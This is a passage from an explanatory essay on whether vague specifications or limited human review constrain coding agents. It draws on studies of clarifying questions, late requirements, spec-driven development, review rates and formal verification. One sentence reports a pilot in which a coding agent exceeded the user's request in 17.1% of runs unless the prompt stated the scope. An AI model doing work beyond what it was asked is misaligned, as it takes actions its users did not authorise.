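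By contrast, GPT-5.6 Luna gained 43 points from asking questions in SWE-Clar, where agents finished the conversation before they wrote any code. An agent in a longer exchange might do better if it kept a written list of requirements and checked its work against the whole list after each new message.

### How often agents stop to ask at work

Anthropic's study includes 500,000 Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it, in 16.4% of turns compared with 7.1%, according to figures the software vendor Cosmic quotes from the study. New users interrupted in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, perhaps because experienced users approve fewer actions before they run and watch for problems instead.

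Only 13% of Claude Code's stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. It stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), and also to gather test results or diagnostic information (21%), obtain passwords or access (12%) and get approval (11%). Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), so some of those interruptions were probably about things Claude Code could have asked about.

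The results from SWE-chat's public sessions are less favourable. Baumann and colleagues report in *Coding Agent Interactions From Real Users in the Wild* (2026) that agents asked for clarification in 3.4% of turns, while users interrupted in 4.5%. The two datasets cover different users and may count questions differently, which could explain why the order is reversed.

Interruptions are also only a small share of users' corrections. In a further 45.7% of turns in SWE-chat, users let the agent finish and then objected to the result. These objections were about 13 times as common as questions from agents, so comparing questions only with interruptions makes agents look more careful than they are. Some of the objections concerned ordinary bugs, which asking a question would not have prevented.

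Neither dataset shows whether agents asked at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong time. It also relied on Claude to classify the sessions. To test the ask-or-guess rule in practice, researchers would need to know what would have happened if the agent had guessed.

### Questions the user cannot answer

A question is worth its cost only if the user can answer it. Let *r* be the chance that she knows the answer, and suppose that the agent falls back on its original guess when she doesn't. The rule becomes

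*r* × (1 − *p*) × *c* > *q*.

In the first example, where the agent had an 80% chance of guessing right, asking a question took 5 minutes and saved 12 on average. If the user knows the answer only 40% of the time, asking saves an average of 4.8 minutes, which is less than the 5 it takes, so the agent should guess.

In most experiments with simulated users, *r* is close to 1 for the questions that matter. Researchers usually start with a complete task and hide part of it, so the simulated user has the answer. In ClarifyCodeBench, the answers come directly from the deleted text. The simulated reporter in Ambig-SWE can reply that it lacks some information, but it has everything the researchers removed. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that it may be more cooperative than a real person. Wu and colleagues say their simulated user works best when goals and constraints are clear.

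Realistic wording does not remove this problem, because a request can sound natural even when the person behind it has a ready answer to every question, which many real users do not have. Two experts rated 50 of ClarEval's requests about as natural as real questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask for help, with scores of 4.12 and 4.25 out of 5.

Asking therefore probably helps less than the measured gains suggest when users are still working out what they want, like the shop owner with her cancelled order.

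## Requirements that users discover only by seeing working software

The shop owner had no view on cancelled orders until she saw a customer's name on her list and objected. If some preferences form only when users see a working version, even a user with unlimited time could not write a complete specification in advance.

She may have objected because she had forgotten to mention a rule she already followed, or because she had learned a fact, such as that customers who cancel within the hour still appear in the records. Or she may have made up her mind on the spot. The first two explanations are consistent with true requirements that exist before the program does. But if she decided on the spot, she might have decided differently after seeing a different version first, so the specification gap had no definite size when she typed her request.

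### Prototyping and growing software

Brooks wrote in 1986 that "the client does not know what he wants." He said clients usually don't know which questions need answers and have almost never thought about the problem in enough detail. Even "make it work like our old manual system" is too simple, because nobody wants exactly that. It is also hard to imagine from a description how software will behave when it runs. Brooks concluded that clients, even with an engineer's help, could not specify a modern product completely and correctly before trying some versions of it. He therefore thought companies were making a fundamental mistake when they wrote a specification, collected bids and then had the system built.

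He recommended rapid prototyping. A prototype performs the main functions and simulates the important interfaces, but it can be slow and usually ignores exceptions and invalid input. This matters for the shop owner because a cancelled order is an exception, and she noticed it only because the program ran on her real customers.

Brooks also argued for growing software, an idea he took from the software engineer Harlan Mills. The team first gets a program running that only calls empty placeholder functions, then fills these in one at a time, so the client always has a working system to react to. Brooks reported that teams in his software engineering class could grow much more complex programs in four months than they could build in the usual way. This was a teacher's observation rather than a controlled comparison, and he thought enthusiasm explained some of the difference.

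Evidence is mixed for the common belief among engineers that late changes are ruinously expensive, which would make it reckless to wait for the client's reaction. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) traces the belief to Boehm, who wrote with Victor Basili that fixing a problem after delivery often costs about 100 times as much as fixing it during requirements and design, but about five times as much for small, non-critical systems. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016) found no trace of the effect in 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. One explanation it suggests is that the effect dates from the era of punch cards and no longer holds on every project.

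The 2023 paper predicts that the cost of fixing an error will rise most when the error has become part of the architecture, a contract or live data. The shop owner cannot recall letters she has already posted, even though she can change the rule for her list at any time.

### Preferences that people construct while choosing

Psychologists have evidence that people work out some preferences only when they have to choose. In experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971, many people chose a bet that would probably pay a small amount over one that might pay a large amount, but put a higher price on the riskier bet. If they had relied on a fixed value for each bet, they would have put the higher price on the bet they chose. A common explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws attention to the odds. Slovic later used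 the term "construction of preference" for working out preferences in this way.

If software preferences behave similarly, the way an agent asks can change what the user wants. The shop owner might say 90 if the agent asks how many days without a login make an account inactive, but insist on two years if it shows her the customers whose accounts a 90-day rule would delete.

The experiments used choices between closely matched bets, so they are weak evidence about requirements with an obvious answer, such as not charging customers twice, which nobody needs a prototype to discover. Users are more likely to need one for layouts, wording, default settings and cut-offs, because they have several acceptable options and weak reasons to prefer one.

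### Modelling a user who is still finding out

In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained language models to help users who can't yet say exactly what they want. In their opening example, a user asks for a personal essay with a "unique tone" but can't describe that tone. She finds a very emotional draft too much and a toned-down one too distant. After seeing both, she realises she wants something restrained but still revealing.

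They represent the intents she has discovered by turn *t* as a set *I*ₜ that can only grow:

*I*₀ ⊆ *I*₁ ⊆ … ⊆ *I*_T.

The intents form a tree that runs from broad to specific. A simulated user who wants a poem about an animal may discover that she wants it to be about a pet, and then about a cat. She can state only what she has discovered so far, so the open question "What kind of pet?" doesn't help her. A draft about a cat, or a direct question about cats, lets her discover that she wants a cat. Drafts about the wrong animals also help, because ruling those animals out gradually brings her closer. During training, the model earns one point for each newly discovered intent and loses up to one point for a long reply.

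Telling a model to support discovery had mixed results. Llama's discovery score for drawings fell from 45.6% to 40.0%, as it mostly asked questions the simulated user could not answer. Qwen, which offered concrete options, saw its score for creative writing rise from 35.2% to 39.0%. Training raised discovery by around 10% over the best alternatives and shortened conversations by 32%. In a study with 75 people doing writing tasks, users of the trained model were more satisfied and finished sooner. The gains carried over to web development in simulation, but Kim and colleagues did not test the model on software with real users.

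Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, use a different formalism. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, describes acting without being able to see everything that matters. At turn *t*, the state of the conversation is

*s*ₜ = (*x*\*, *i*ₜ, *h*ₜ),

where *x*\* is the complete task, *i*ₜ is the part of it that the user has worked out or revealed, and *h*ₜ is the conversation so far. The assistant sees only *h*ₜ. One simulated shopper begins with "I need something to keep him busy" and actually wants a particular toy excavator. After every turn, the assistant ranks 15 possible tasks, so a random guess would be right about 7% of the time.

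When the opening request was abstract, 14 models on average identified the right task in 22% of shopping conversations, 28% of professional tasks and 32% of command-line tasks. People in the same setting reached 48%. The models scored 81% to 88% on the shopping tasks when they had the full description, so most failures came from not finding out what the user wanted. GPT-5.4 typically stopped asking after one or two turns. The models ran at their lowest reasoning setting, which may have lowered the scores, though Gemini 3.1 Pro still reached 61% on the command-line tasks.

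Dai and colleagues also put a price on the user's time. Their reward is

1.5 × *r* − 0.02 × *T*,

where *T* is the number of turns and *r* runs from 0 to 1 according to how highly the assistant ranks the right task. With 15 candidates, moving the right task up one place adds 1.5 / 14 ≈ 0.107, which is worth about five more turns. A busier user would justify a higher price per turn and a shorter conversation.

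Neither model covers the hardest case, in which users form their intent during the exchange. In the POMDP, *x*\* never changes, and only the user's grasp of it improves. Kim and colleagues build their trees from finished stories, articles and drawings, so every simulated user also has a fixed intent. They acknowledge that they model the discovery of intents rather than their construction, and that an assistant would have more influence over people who construct them. Researchers could not score such a conversation against a hidden answer, because the answer would depend on what the assistant had shown the user.

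### Late requirements in real coding sessions

*Requirements After the First Edit*, by Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, examines 3,553 recorded sessions from SWE-chat to see what happens when a user adds a requirement after the agent has started. According to *The 2× Rework Tax* (2026), a detailed account of the study, the researchers replayed the recorded edits to reconstruct the code at each moment. They used two language models to identify where users introduced new requirements. They then compared the edit after each new requirement with up to three others in the same session that did not follow a new requirement and began with a similar amount of code.

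In the five edits after a late requirement, agents deleted or replaced an average of 57.5 lines of their own code, compared with 29.4 in the matched cases, a ratio of 1.96 (95% interval 1.31 to 2.82). Most of the lost code had seemed settled, since 74% of the lines had survived at least three earlier edits.

The exact ratio is uncertain. A stricter matching method reduced it to 1.66, with an interval from 0.97 to 2.71. Moved or reformatted lines can also look like deletions, but a measure that ignores them gave a higher ratio of 2.28. The average difference was only 28 lines, which an agent can handle in moments, though a programmer would have found it annoying.

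Jiang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment in which two agents worked on 25 tasks and received one extra constraint either at the start or in a second round. Agents changed 9.3 lines in the second round when the constraint came late and 0.1 when it came early, since in the early case they had nothing left to do. Over both rounds, one of the agents, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed fewer lines when the constraint came late. Final programs passed 92.9% of tests with the late constraint and 95.0% with the early one. In another test, the researchers warned agents that a constraint was coming and found no sign that the warning reduced rework (the effect was 0.16 lines, with an interval from −0.56 to 1.06).

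The sessions give only limited support to the idea that users discover requirements by looking at the program. Among 730 late requirements with a clear trigger, the models attributed 16% to something the user saw in the implementation, 2% to outside events and 82% to the user's preferences. A transcript records when a user stated a preference, not when she formed it, so *The 2× Rework Tax* goes too far in treating the 82% as things users could have said at the start. The two models also agreed less on triggers than on most other labels. But if the labels are roughly right, seeing working software prompts a minority of late requirements, at least among developers who work on public code.

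Only 11% of late requirements contradicted an earlier request. Nearly half narrowed what the agent could do, and about a third added something. *DiscoverLLM* assumes that intents only accumulate, which is therefore a fair approximation for most of these cases.

Some requirements may start with the agent. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) finds that developers refine the scope, add constraints and approve the agent's proposals as they go. A developer who approves a proposal may never have considered the feature before the agent suggested it. Across 34 multi-session tasks in the paper, when more of the requirements first appeared in later sessions, more of the final code did too, with a correlation of 0.69.

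### Writing the specification first

In spec-driven development, the user settles as much as possible before the agent writes code. *Spec-Driven Development* describes this process in GitHub's Spec Kit, where one command turns a prompt into a detailed specification, another produces a technical plan, and a third divides the plan into tasks. The agent then writes the code one task at a time. A person reviews and corrects the output of each phase before the next begins. Amazon's Kiro similarly takes the user through requirements, design and a task list before it generates code.

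The guide's example is a request to "Add photo sharing to my app", which leaves the file format, size limit, storage and permissions open. In a better specification, the app accepts JPEG or PNG files up to 10 megabytes, shrinks each photo to at most 1,024 pixels, and lets only the uploader delete it. A user can decide who may delete photos without seeing the app, but she may not know whether 1,024 pixels is enough until she sees photos of her own products on the screen.

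Writing the specification first clearly helps when other people depend on the result. The guide describes a financial company whose services often failed when they ran together because the teams had made different assumptions. A prototype of a single service would not have revealed this disagreement. After the company required teams to agree on interface descriptions before coding, integration time fell by 75%, though this is a before-and-after figure from one company.

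A written boundary can also keep an agent from doing too much. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a pilot by Qu and colleagues in which Claude Code, running the model GLM-4.6, attempted 76 harmless tasks. The agent went beyond the request in 17.1% of runs, but never did when the prompt ended with a statement of what was in and out of scope. A user can often write such a boundary before knowing what she wants within it.

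### Building first to find the specification

Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, prefers to build a new application before specifying it fully. In *Make All Your Tokens (and Your Brainwork) Count*, he recommends spending 10 minutes on an inferior specification, letting an agent build a prototype in about 20, and then examining the result and revising, rather than thinking for an hour before any code exists. Many of his first versions had confusing screens, and he doubts he could have foreseen this with any amount of planning. His rule is "AI tokens are cheap; human tokens are gold", where tokens are the words each side contributes.

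If examining a prototype takes five minutes, each round takes 15 minutes of Ng's time. A first version built from a specification that took an hour to write would take him 65. The longer specification saves him time only if it avoids at least four later rounds of revision. It might do that for a payment system with many known rules, but it won't if the later rounds are about screens he could not have pictured.

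For large systems, Ng would still choose the database, the division into services, outside dependencies and the interfaces between parts early in the project, because these are hard to change later. He also tells the agent to record important decisions in a specification file, and sometimes to add a test to keep a problem from returning. His method therefore ends with a written specification too, and people using spec-driven development may revise theirs when a working program shows that it was wrong. The main difference is whether the user does most of her thinking before or after the first version.

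### What measured comparisons show

The template experiment by Onagh and Nayebi is the closest to a direct test of writing rules down first. People who had not written down explicit rules produced more failures and overestimated how correct their programs were by about 23 percentage points, while those who had written them judged their programs more cautiously. Relying on looking at a prototype is therefore risky, because a program can look finished while breaking rules that nobody thought to check. An ordinary demonstration would reveal confusing screens but not the double charge at the checkout.

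The participants then had to add a new requirement, such as never suggesting a Friday meeting that starts after 15:00. More submissions from those with the most complete specifications broke something that had worked before, but each of these submissions lost less of its earlier functionality.

Building first depends on agents being able to revise code without breaking what already works. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), agents built newly requested behaviour on their first response in 77.3% of cases, but 11.4% of the requirements their code had already met failed at a later check. At that rate, a program that meets 20 requirements would lose about two. The user may not notice either failure, because she is looking at the part she asked to change.

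When a user sees a working version and decides she wants something else, her new request conflicts with an earlier one. Agents can find such changes harder than additions. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) tested agents over many rounds of changes to a program. In rounds one to three, they passed 43.2% of the rounds that extended the program, 31.9% of those that corrected something and 25.0% of those that conflicted with an earlier request. In rounds four to six, all three rates were about 24%.

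In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the new requirements, so people never got to try a program and change their own minds. The experiments measure the harm from late requirements but not what users gain by discovering them.

### How much to specify before building

An O'Reilly essay on specifications for agents argues that a moderate amount of specification minimizes total effort. A user who specifies too little has to keep reviewing and correcting the work, while one who specifies too much puts more effort into writing than she saves, and the agent may confuse current requirements with old plans. The essay recommends more specification for predictable work, such as connecting two services, and for chains of agents that pass work to one another. It recommends less for exploratory work, where it suggests stating what must and must not happen and leaving the outcome open.

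The essay offers no measurements, but a simple model shows when the claim holds. Suppose the user spends *t* minutes specifying and would otherwise need *R* minutes for corrections. If each further 20 minutes of specifying removes the same proportion of the remaining corrections, her total time is

*t* + *R* × e^(−*t*/20).

| Minutes spent specifying | Total if *R* = 120 | Total if *R* = 60 | Total if *R* = 15 |
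|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 60 | 15 |
| 20 | 64 | 42 | 26 |
| 36 | 56 | 46 | 38 |
| 60 | 66 | 63 | 61 |
| 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |

The best amount of writing is 20 × ln(*R*/20) minutes, or about 36 when *R* is 120 and 22 when *R* is 60. When *R* is 20 or less, she should start building at once. So the less time corrections take, the less she should specify in advance. Requirements that she can discover only by seeing the program add the same number of minutes to every row. They don't change the best amount, but they mean that no amount of writing eliminates corrections.

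Making code easier to generate reduces only part of *R*. For each correction, the agent must edit the code, which takes almost no effort from the user, but she must also notice the problem and explain it. If she spends most of an hour of corrections looking at screens, a faster agent barely reduces *R*.

### Cheap code and the user's attention

A working version helps people find out what they want, so making code easier to produce also makes specifying easier. This complicates the test for a binding constraint, because the specification should stay fixed during the test but improves when code generation does.

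The manager of the team in the first section has 20 hours a week and spends five on each feature, which limits the team to four features. Suppose that reacting to two throwaway prototypes lets the manager decide in four hours instead. At the original 30 hours per version, the two prototypes and the final version would take 90 hours of coding, so the team's 300 hours would cover only 3.3 features a week, fewer than without prototypes. If agents cut each version to three hours of work, the team can ship five features a week. The manager's time is still the binding constraint, but faster coding makes prototyping practical, so each feature needs less of that time.

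This works only if prototypes save more of the manager's time than they use. If trying the versions raised the total to six hours per feature, output would fall to 3.3 features a week even if the code took no time to write. *What If People Learn Requirements Over Time?* (2017) describes an older form of the same problem. Taking longer to collect requirements makes mistakes less likely, provided the world does not change in the meantime. Short cycles of building and revising avoid the wait but require rework and constant contact with the people who know what they need.

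That rework takes much less effort with agents, so the user's attention may now be scarcer than written specifications or code. An agent can save some of that attention by showing the shop owner only the customers on whom two versions of her list differ.

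## Whether checking the software is the tighter constraint

When the shop owner looks through the customers where two versions of her list differ, she is checking the program as well as specifying it. Many engineers think checking now limits software more than specification does, because agents produce code faster than people can read, test and take responsibility for it.

The best argument for this view is that the work of reviewing grows faster than the work of specifying. A two-sentence request can produce 1,500 lines of code. How much work it takes to specify software depends mainly on how many decisions the user cares about, while every added line is more to review, and people read no faster than they did before agents. Checking also comes last, so the reviewer may be the only person who could still catch a misunderstood request or a coding mistake. A bank that lets an agent change its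 payment system also needs somebody to answer for the changes. If that person insists on understanding each one, the bank can't release them any faster than she can understand them.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests (accepted sets of changes) per engineer within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of coding tools. Its records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

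The researchers compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI. They estimated what would have happened anyway from colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. For example, if a developer's output rose by 50% after starting to use AI while those colleagues' output rose by 10%, the estimated effect would be 1.5 / 1.1, an increase of about 36%.

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
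|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Output doubled, but that figure includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. After controlling for each calendar month, He and colleagues attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI at April 2026 levels of use. Two stricter methods, which average the effect over all the months since adoption, give increases of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size.

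More developers were active by the end, so total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month and approved roughly twice as many without a comment.

These figures give a rough idea of how much review could have limited the company. Before the target, reviewers commented on 39 of every 100 pull requests. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 before the target, and reviewers commented on about 65 of them. If the company had still required comments on 39% of pull requests, and reviewers could not have commented on more than 65, it could have merged only about 167, and its output would have grown 1.7-fold instead of 3.1-fold.

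The company avoided this limit by doing less human review per change. Checking therefore limits output only if a team keeps its standard fixed. Whether the company lost anything depends on what the missing reviews would have caught.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly. In the week after an AI-written change was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. Developers who used AI seem to have been busier in general, and there was no clear sign that they made extra repairs.

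The researchers acknowledge that these measures would miss many problems, including defects that nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to change. The measures would also miss a working feature that no customer wants, since nobody has an urgent reason to remove it. The researchers did not have the company's issue tracker, so they could not compare a pull request with the request that prompted it.

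AI use does not inevitably reduce human review either. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, much the same share as before agents came into use. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. A few very productive contributors may therefore account for most of it.

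### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the work of more than 100,000 developers from lines of code to published software. They combined public GitHub activity with Microsoft's records of who used its coding tools. Each developer who adopted a tool was paired with one who never did and whose activity had been similar on the same date a year earlier. They used the earlier year because developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately.

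The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete that suggests code as a developer types, agents that a developer supervises, and agents that work alone. The table shows output after adoption as a multiple of output before. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a numbered version for users. The last two columns come from a formula the researchers fitted to the autocomplete results.

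| Output | All three generations, measured | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, formula | Unlimited code, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 | 3.28 | (input) | (input) |
| Files changed | 3.9 | 1.51 | 1.54 | 1.59 |
| Commits | 2.8 | 1.36 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.20 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 | 1.14 | 1.13 | 1.14 |
| Releases | 1.3 | 1.10 | 1.09 | 1.09 |

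Adopters of all three generations therefore made 180% more commits but only about 30% more releases. To explain the decline, Demirer and colleagues treat software production as a chain in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. If the earlier stage produces *A* times as much and the human effort stays the same, the next stage produces

[*θ* × *A*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1) / *σ*,

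times as much as before. Here *θ* measures how strongly a stage depends on the output of the one before, and *σ* measures how easily more of that output can replace human effort. The best fit is *θ* = 0.75 and *σ* = 0.25, which makes *ρ* equal to −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, so the formula predicts that files changed will grow by a factor of (0.75 × 3.28⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3), or 1.54. Applying it again to 1.54 gives the figure for commits, and so on down the column.

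With *σ* this low, extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. As *A* grows without limit, the first term vanishes and the next stage grows by at most 0.25^(−1/3), or 59%. After five stages, unlimited code would raise releases by about 9.5%, compared with the formula's prediction of 9.1% for autocomplete. By this estimate, autocomplete had already provided nearly all the possible gain from writing code faster. Agents raised releases by more, which Demirer and colleagues attribute to the agents' help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests.

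This is good evidence that something other than writing code limits releases, but it does not show that checking is the cause. The human effort in the model includes review, coordination and design decisions, and deciding what a feature should do could fall under any of these. In the model, AI output is also useless until a person has reviewed it, but the company He and colleagues studied merged nearly a third of its pull requests without human review. Releases are also an imperfect measure of output, because a team that releases monthly may keep that schedule and put twice as many features into each version.

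### New apps and the people who use them

Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps in software marketplaces. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. Google's Play Store and the Chrome Web Store, which offers browser add-ons, also received more new apps. But the total use of each month's new apps during their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise in any of the three stores. On the App Store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

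The researchers go too far in concluding that the additional apps didn't help people find software that suited them better. If the number of new apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings would still rise by a third. Some people may also have switched to an app they preferred without using more apps in total.

Each of the main findings has at least three possible explanations.

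| Finding | If checking is scarce | If specification is scarce | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers comment on a smaller share of changes | They have run out of time | They don't know what the change should do | An AI reviewer has already made the point |
| Releases rise less than commits | Finished changes wait for review or testing | Teams build features and then find they need something else | Each release contains more changes |
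| New apps attract no additional use | Bugs drive early users away | The apps do things that few people want | Users never come across them |

Neither study compared well-specified work with poorly specified work, so neither can separate these causes. One result from the company is consistent with both views. AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Older code tends to contain more unrecorded decisions, which make a change harder to request correctly and harder to review. It also uses older technology, which agents may be worse at.

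### A check needs something to check against

A reviewer who saw only the shop owner's request to "remove duplicates" would approve the program that kept customer 2 on the list. Adding reviewers or giving them more time would not help, because they still wouldn't know that the list was for customers who had bought only once.

A reviewer without a specification can still find some faults, such as crashes, printed passwords and lost data, because nearly all software should avoid them. For everything particular to the shop, she has to compare the program with her guess about what the owner wants. The agent also had to guess, and it may have made the same guess.

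Suppose agents build 100 features. Of these, 20 do the wrong thing because the request left something out, and another 10 contain coding mistakes. Reviewers who know only the requests catch 8 of the coding mistakes, which leaves 22 faulty features. Perfect reviewers with the same requests would catch all 10 but still leave 20 faulty features. If better requests prevented half of the 20 misunderstandings, the original reviewers would leave 12.

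### Turning a request into a checkable condition

*Intent formalization* means translating an informal request into conditions that a computer can check. Lahiri arranges these conditions from partial to complete. A test gives one input and its correct output. A contract states what must be true of the output for every valid input, and a program can check the contract each time the code runs or try to prove in advance that the code meets it. The most complete specifications are written in specialised languages, and a tool can generate correct code from them.

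Sorting shows how easily a condition can leave something out. A user has the list 3, 1, 2, 1 and asks for it in ascending order. An obvious condition for an output *b* with *n* numbers is

*b*₁ ≤ *b*₂ ≤ … ≤ *b*ₙ,

which says that no number is smaller than the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. The table shows what happens as the user adds conditions.

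| Condition on the output | Useless result that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| In order | An empty list |
| In order and as long as the input | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| In order, as long as the input, and containing only values from the input | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| In order and containing each value exactly as often as the input does | None, since only 1, 1, 2, 3 qualifies |

The last condition requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input, which leaves exactly one correct answer for a list of numbers. If the list contains customers sorted by spending, though, two may have spent the same amount, and the condition allows either to come first. That could matter if the shop gives a prize to its top ten customers and two tie for tenth place.

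Experts make this kind of mistake too. Lahiri describes a contract GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and forbade repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it. The correct version also requires the result to include every shared element.

An automatic test found the omission. It takes an example with a known correct answer, changes the answer, and checks whether the contract rejects the changed version. A contract that accepts many wrong answers is too weak, and one that rejects the right answer is too strict. The test doesn't need the program, so a user could run it before an agent writes any code. But somebody still has to supply correct examples, and Lahiri points out that only the user can ultimately say what is correct.

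### How well models write specifications

*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test. It collected 13,716 AI-generated files for 762 tasks, each containing a Rust program, a contract and a proof. Verus, a verification tool for Rust, accepts a file if it can prove that the program satisfies the contract, but it does not check whether the contract is the right one. One contract for finding the shortest list in a collection required the result to have the right length but not to come from the collection. Given [1, 2] and [3], it would allow [9].

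The researchers therefore applied three further checks to every file that Verus accepted. They looked for contracts that rule out every input or allow every output, tried each contract on examples, and compared it with a reference contract for the same task. Only 42.3% of the accepted files passed all three without a warning. The examples alone exposed faults in 23.6%. Of the contracts that passed the examples, Verus could prove 63.2% equivalent to the reference.

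The 42.3% probably understates how many contracts were right, because a failed proof of equivalence doesn't show that two contracts differ, and the reference itself can be wrong. In 84.1% of the accepted files that the comparison flagged, Verus could not prove that the new contract allowed everything the reference allowed, so the new contract may be too strict or the reference too loose. The researchers examined 61 suspicious references and judged 36 probably defective. When they repaired one, 10 of the 11 contracts that had failed against it turned out to be equivalent to the repaired version.

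Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested a harder and more realistic case, in which the program may be wrong. They gave three models a written requirement and a C program from a programming contest, and asked for a specification to check the program against the requirement. For the 903 faulty programs, a faithful specification should expose the fault and make verification fail. Each model produced one for only about a quarter of these programs. They had turned off the models' extended reasoning, which may have lowered the scores.

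GPT-5.5's specifications wrongly passed 33 of the 903 faulty programs. Six were too weak to expose the fault, and in the other 27 the model had copied the program's mistake into the specification. An example with a correct program shows how copying can make the proof easier. The task was to count the cells in a diamond that grows by one layer at each step, and the program used the formula 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the program, it used the same formula as the specification, and the verifier proved it at once. When it was also given the requirement, it described the growth step by step, which was closer to the requirement, but the verifier could not complete the proof. A copied formula would have been just as easy to prove if it had been wrong.

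These results allow an estimate of what a successful check means. GPT-5.5's specifications led to a complete proof for 25.2% of the correct programs and 3.7% of the faulty ones. If half of all programs are faulty, the chance that a program with a complete proof is correct is

25.2 / (25.2 + 3.7) ≈ 87%.

A pass is useful evidence, but about one in eight programs that passed would be incorrect, and three quarters of the correct programs would not pass.

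Models do better when somebody else supplies the specification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes tests on DafnyBench, a set of programs that already have specifications but lack some of the hints a verifier needs. The best model completed about 89% of them. The tasks and languages differ too much to compare this directly with the 42.3%, but the results suggest that the specification is often harder to get right than the proof. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) similarly identifies the effort of writing specifications as a fundamental limit on the use of formal verification.

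### What a proof settles

Tests examine a finite number of cases. Bun's tests made almost 1.4 million checks and still missed 19 regressions. A formal proof covers every input that the contract allows, including ones nobody has thought of. Logicians write the result as

{*P*} *C* {*Q*}.

A proof can show that if an input satisfies the condition *P* and the program *C* finishes, the output satisfies the condition *Q*. For sorting, *P* could be that the input is a list of numbers, and *Q* that the output is the same numbers in order. Such a proof closes the implementation gap for the behaviour that *Q* describes, so in the *s* × *b* formula, *b* becomes 1 and only *s*, the chance that the specification is right, remains.

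A proof cannot raise *s*, because the verifier uses only *P*, *C* and *Q*. If no input can satisfy *P*, a program has nothing to fail on, so every program passes. If *Q* requires only that the output be in order, a program that returns an empty list passes. Even a perfect proof of the sorting program does not show whether the shop owner needed her customers sorted by spending or by last visit. A proof also does not cover facts about the world, such as how many visitors can pass the turnstile on one push.

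People therefore still have to validate the specification. Most users cannot read formal notation, but they can judge examples. If an agent asks the shop owner whether customer 2 belongs on the list, she can answer without understanding a condition on how often each number occurs.

### When specifying and checking are the same work

Answering that question gives the agent a requirement and reviewers a test, so the owner's time eases both constraints at once. TiCoder, a tool Lahiri helped develop, is designed to use answers in both ways. Like ClarifyGPT, it compares several candidate programs and asks the user to judge an example on which the programs' outputs differ. For "Find the shared elements from two lists", it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, the tool discards every program that keeps repeats and saves the answer as a test.

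In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. They checked the code better because they had specified more. The study was small, and it used short programming exercises, so the gain might be smaller for a large system, where a few examples cover less of the behaviour.

Extra specification does not always raise output, even if it makes checking easier. The team from the first section has 60 hours a week for checking, and each feature takes ten hours to check. Suppose the manager adds worked examples to every request, so that each feature takes six hours to decide instead of five, and six hours to check instead of ten. If the manager has 40 hours a week, checking was the limit before the change, and output rises from 6 features a week to 6.7. If the manager has only 20 hours, the manager's time was already the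 limit, and output falls from 4 to 3.3. The team could avoid this loss if the reviewers wrote the examples and the manager only corrected them.

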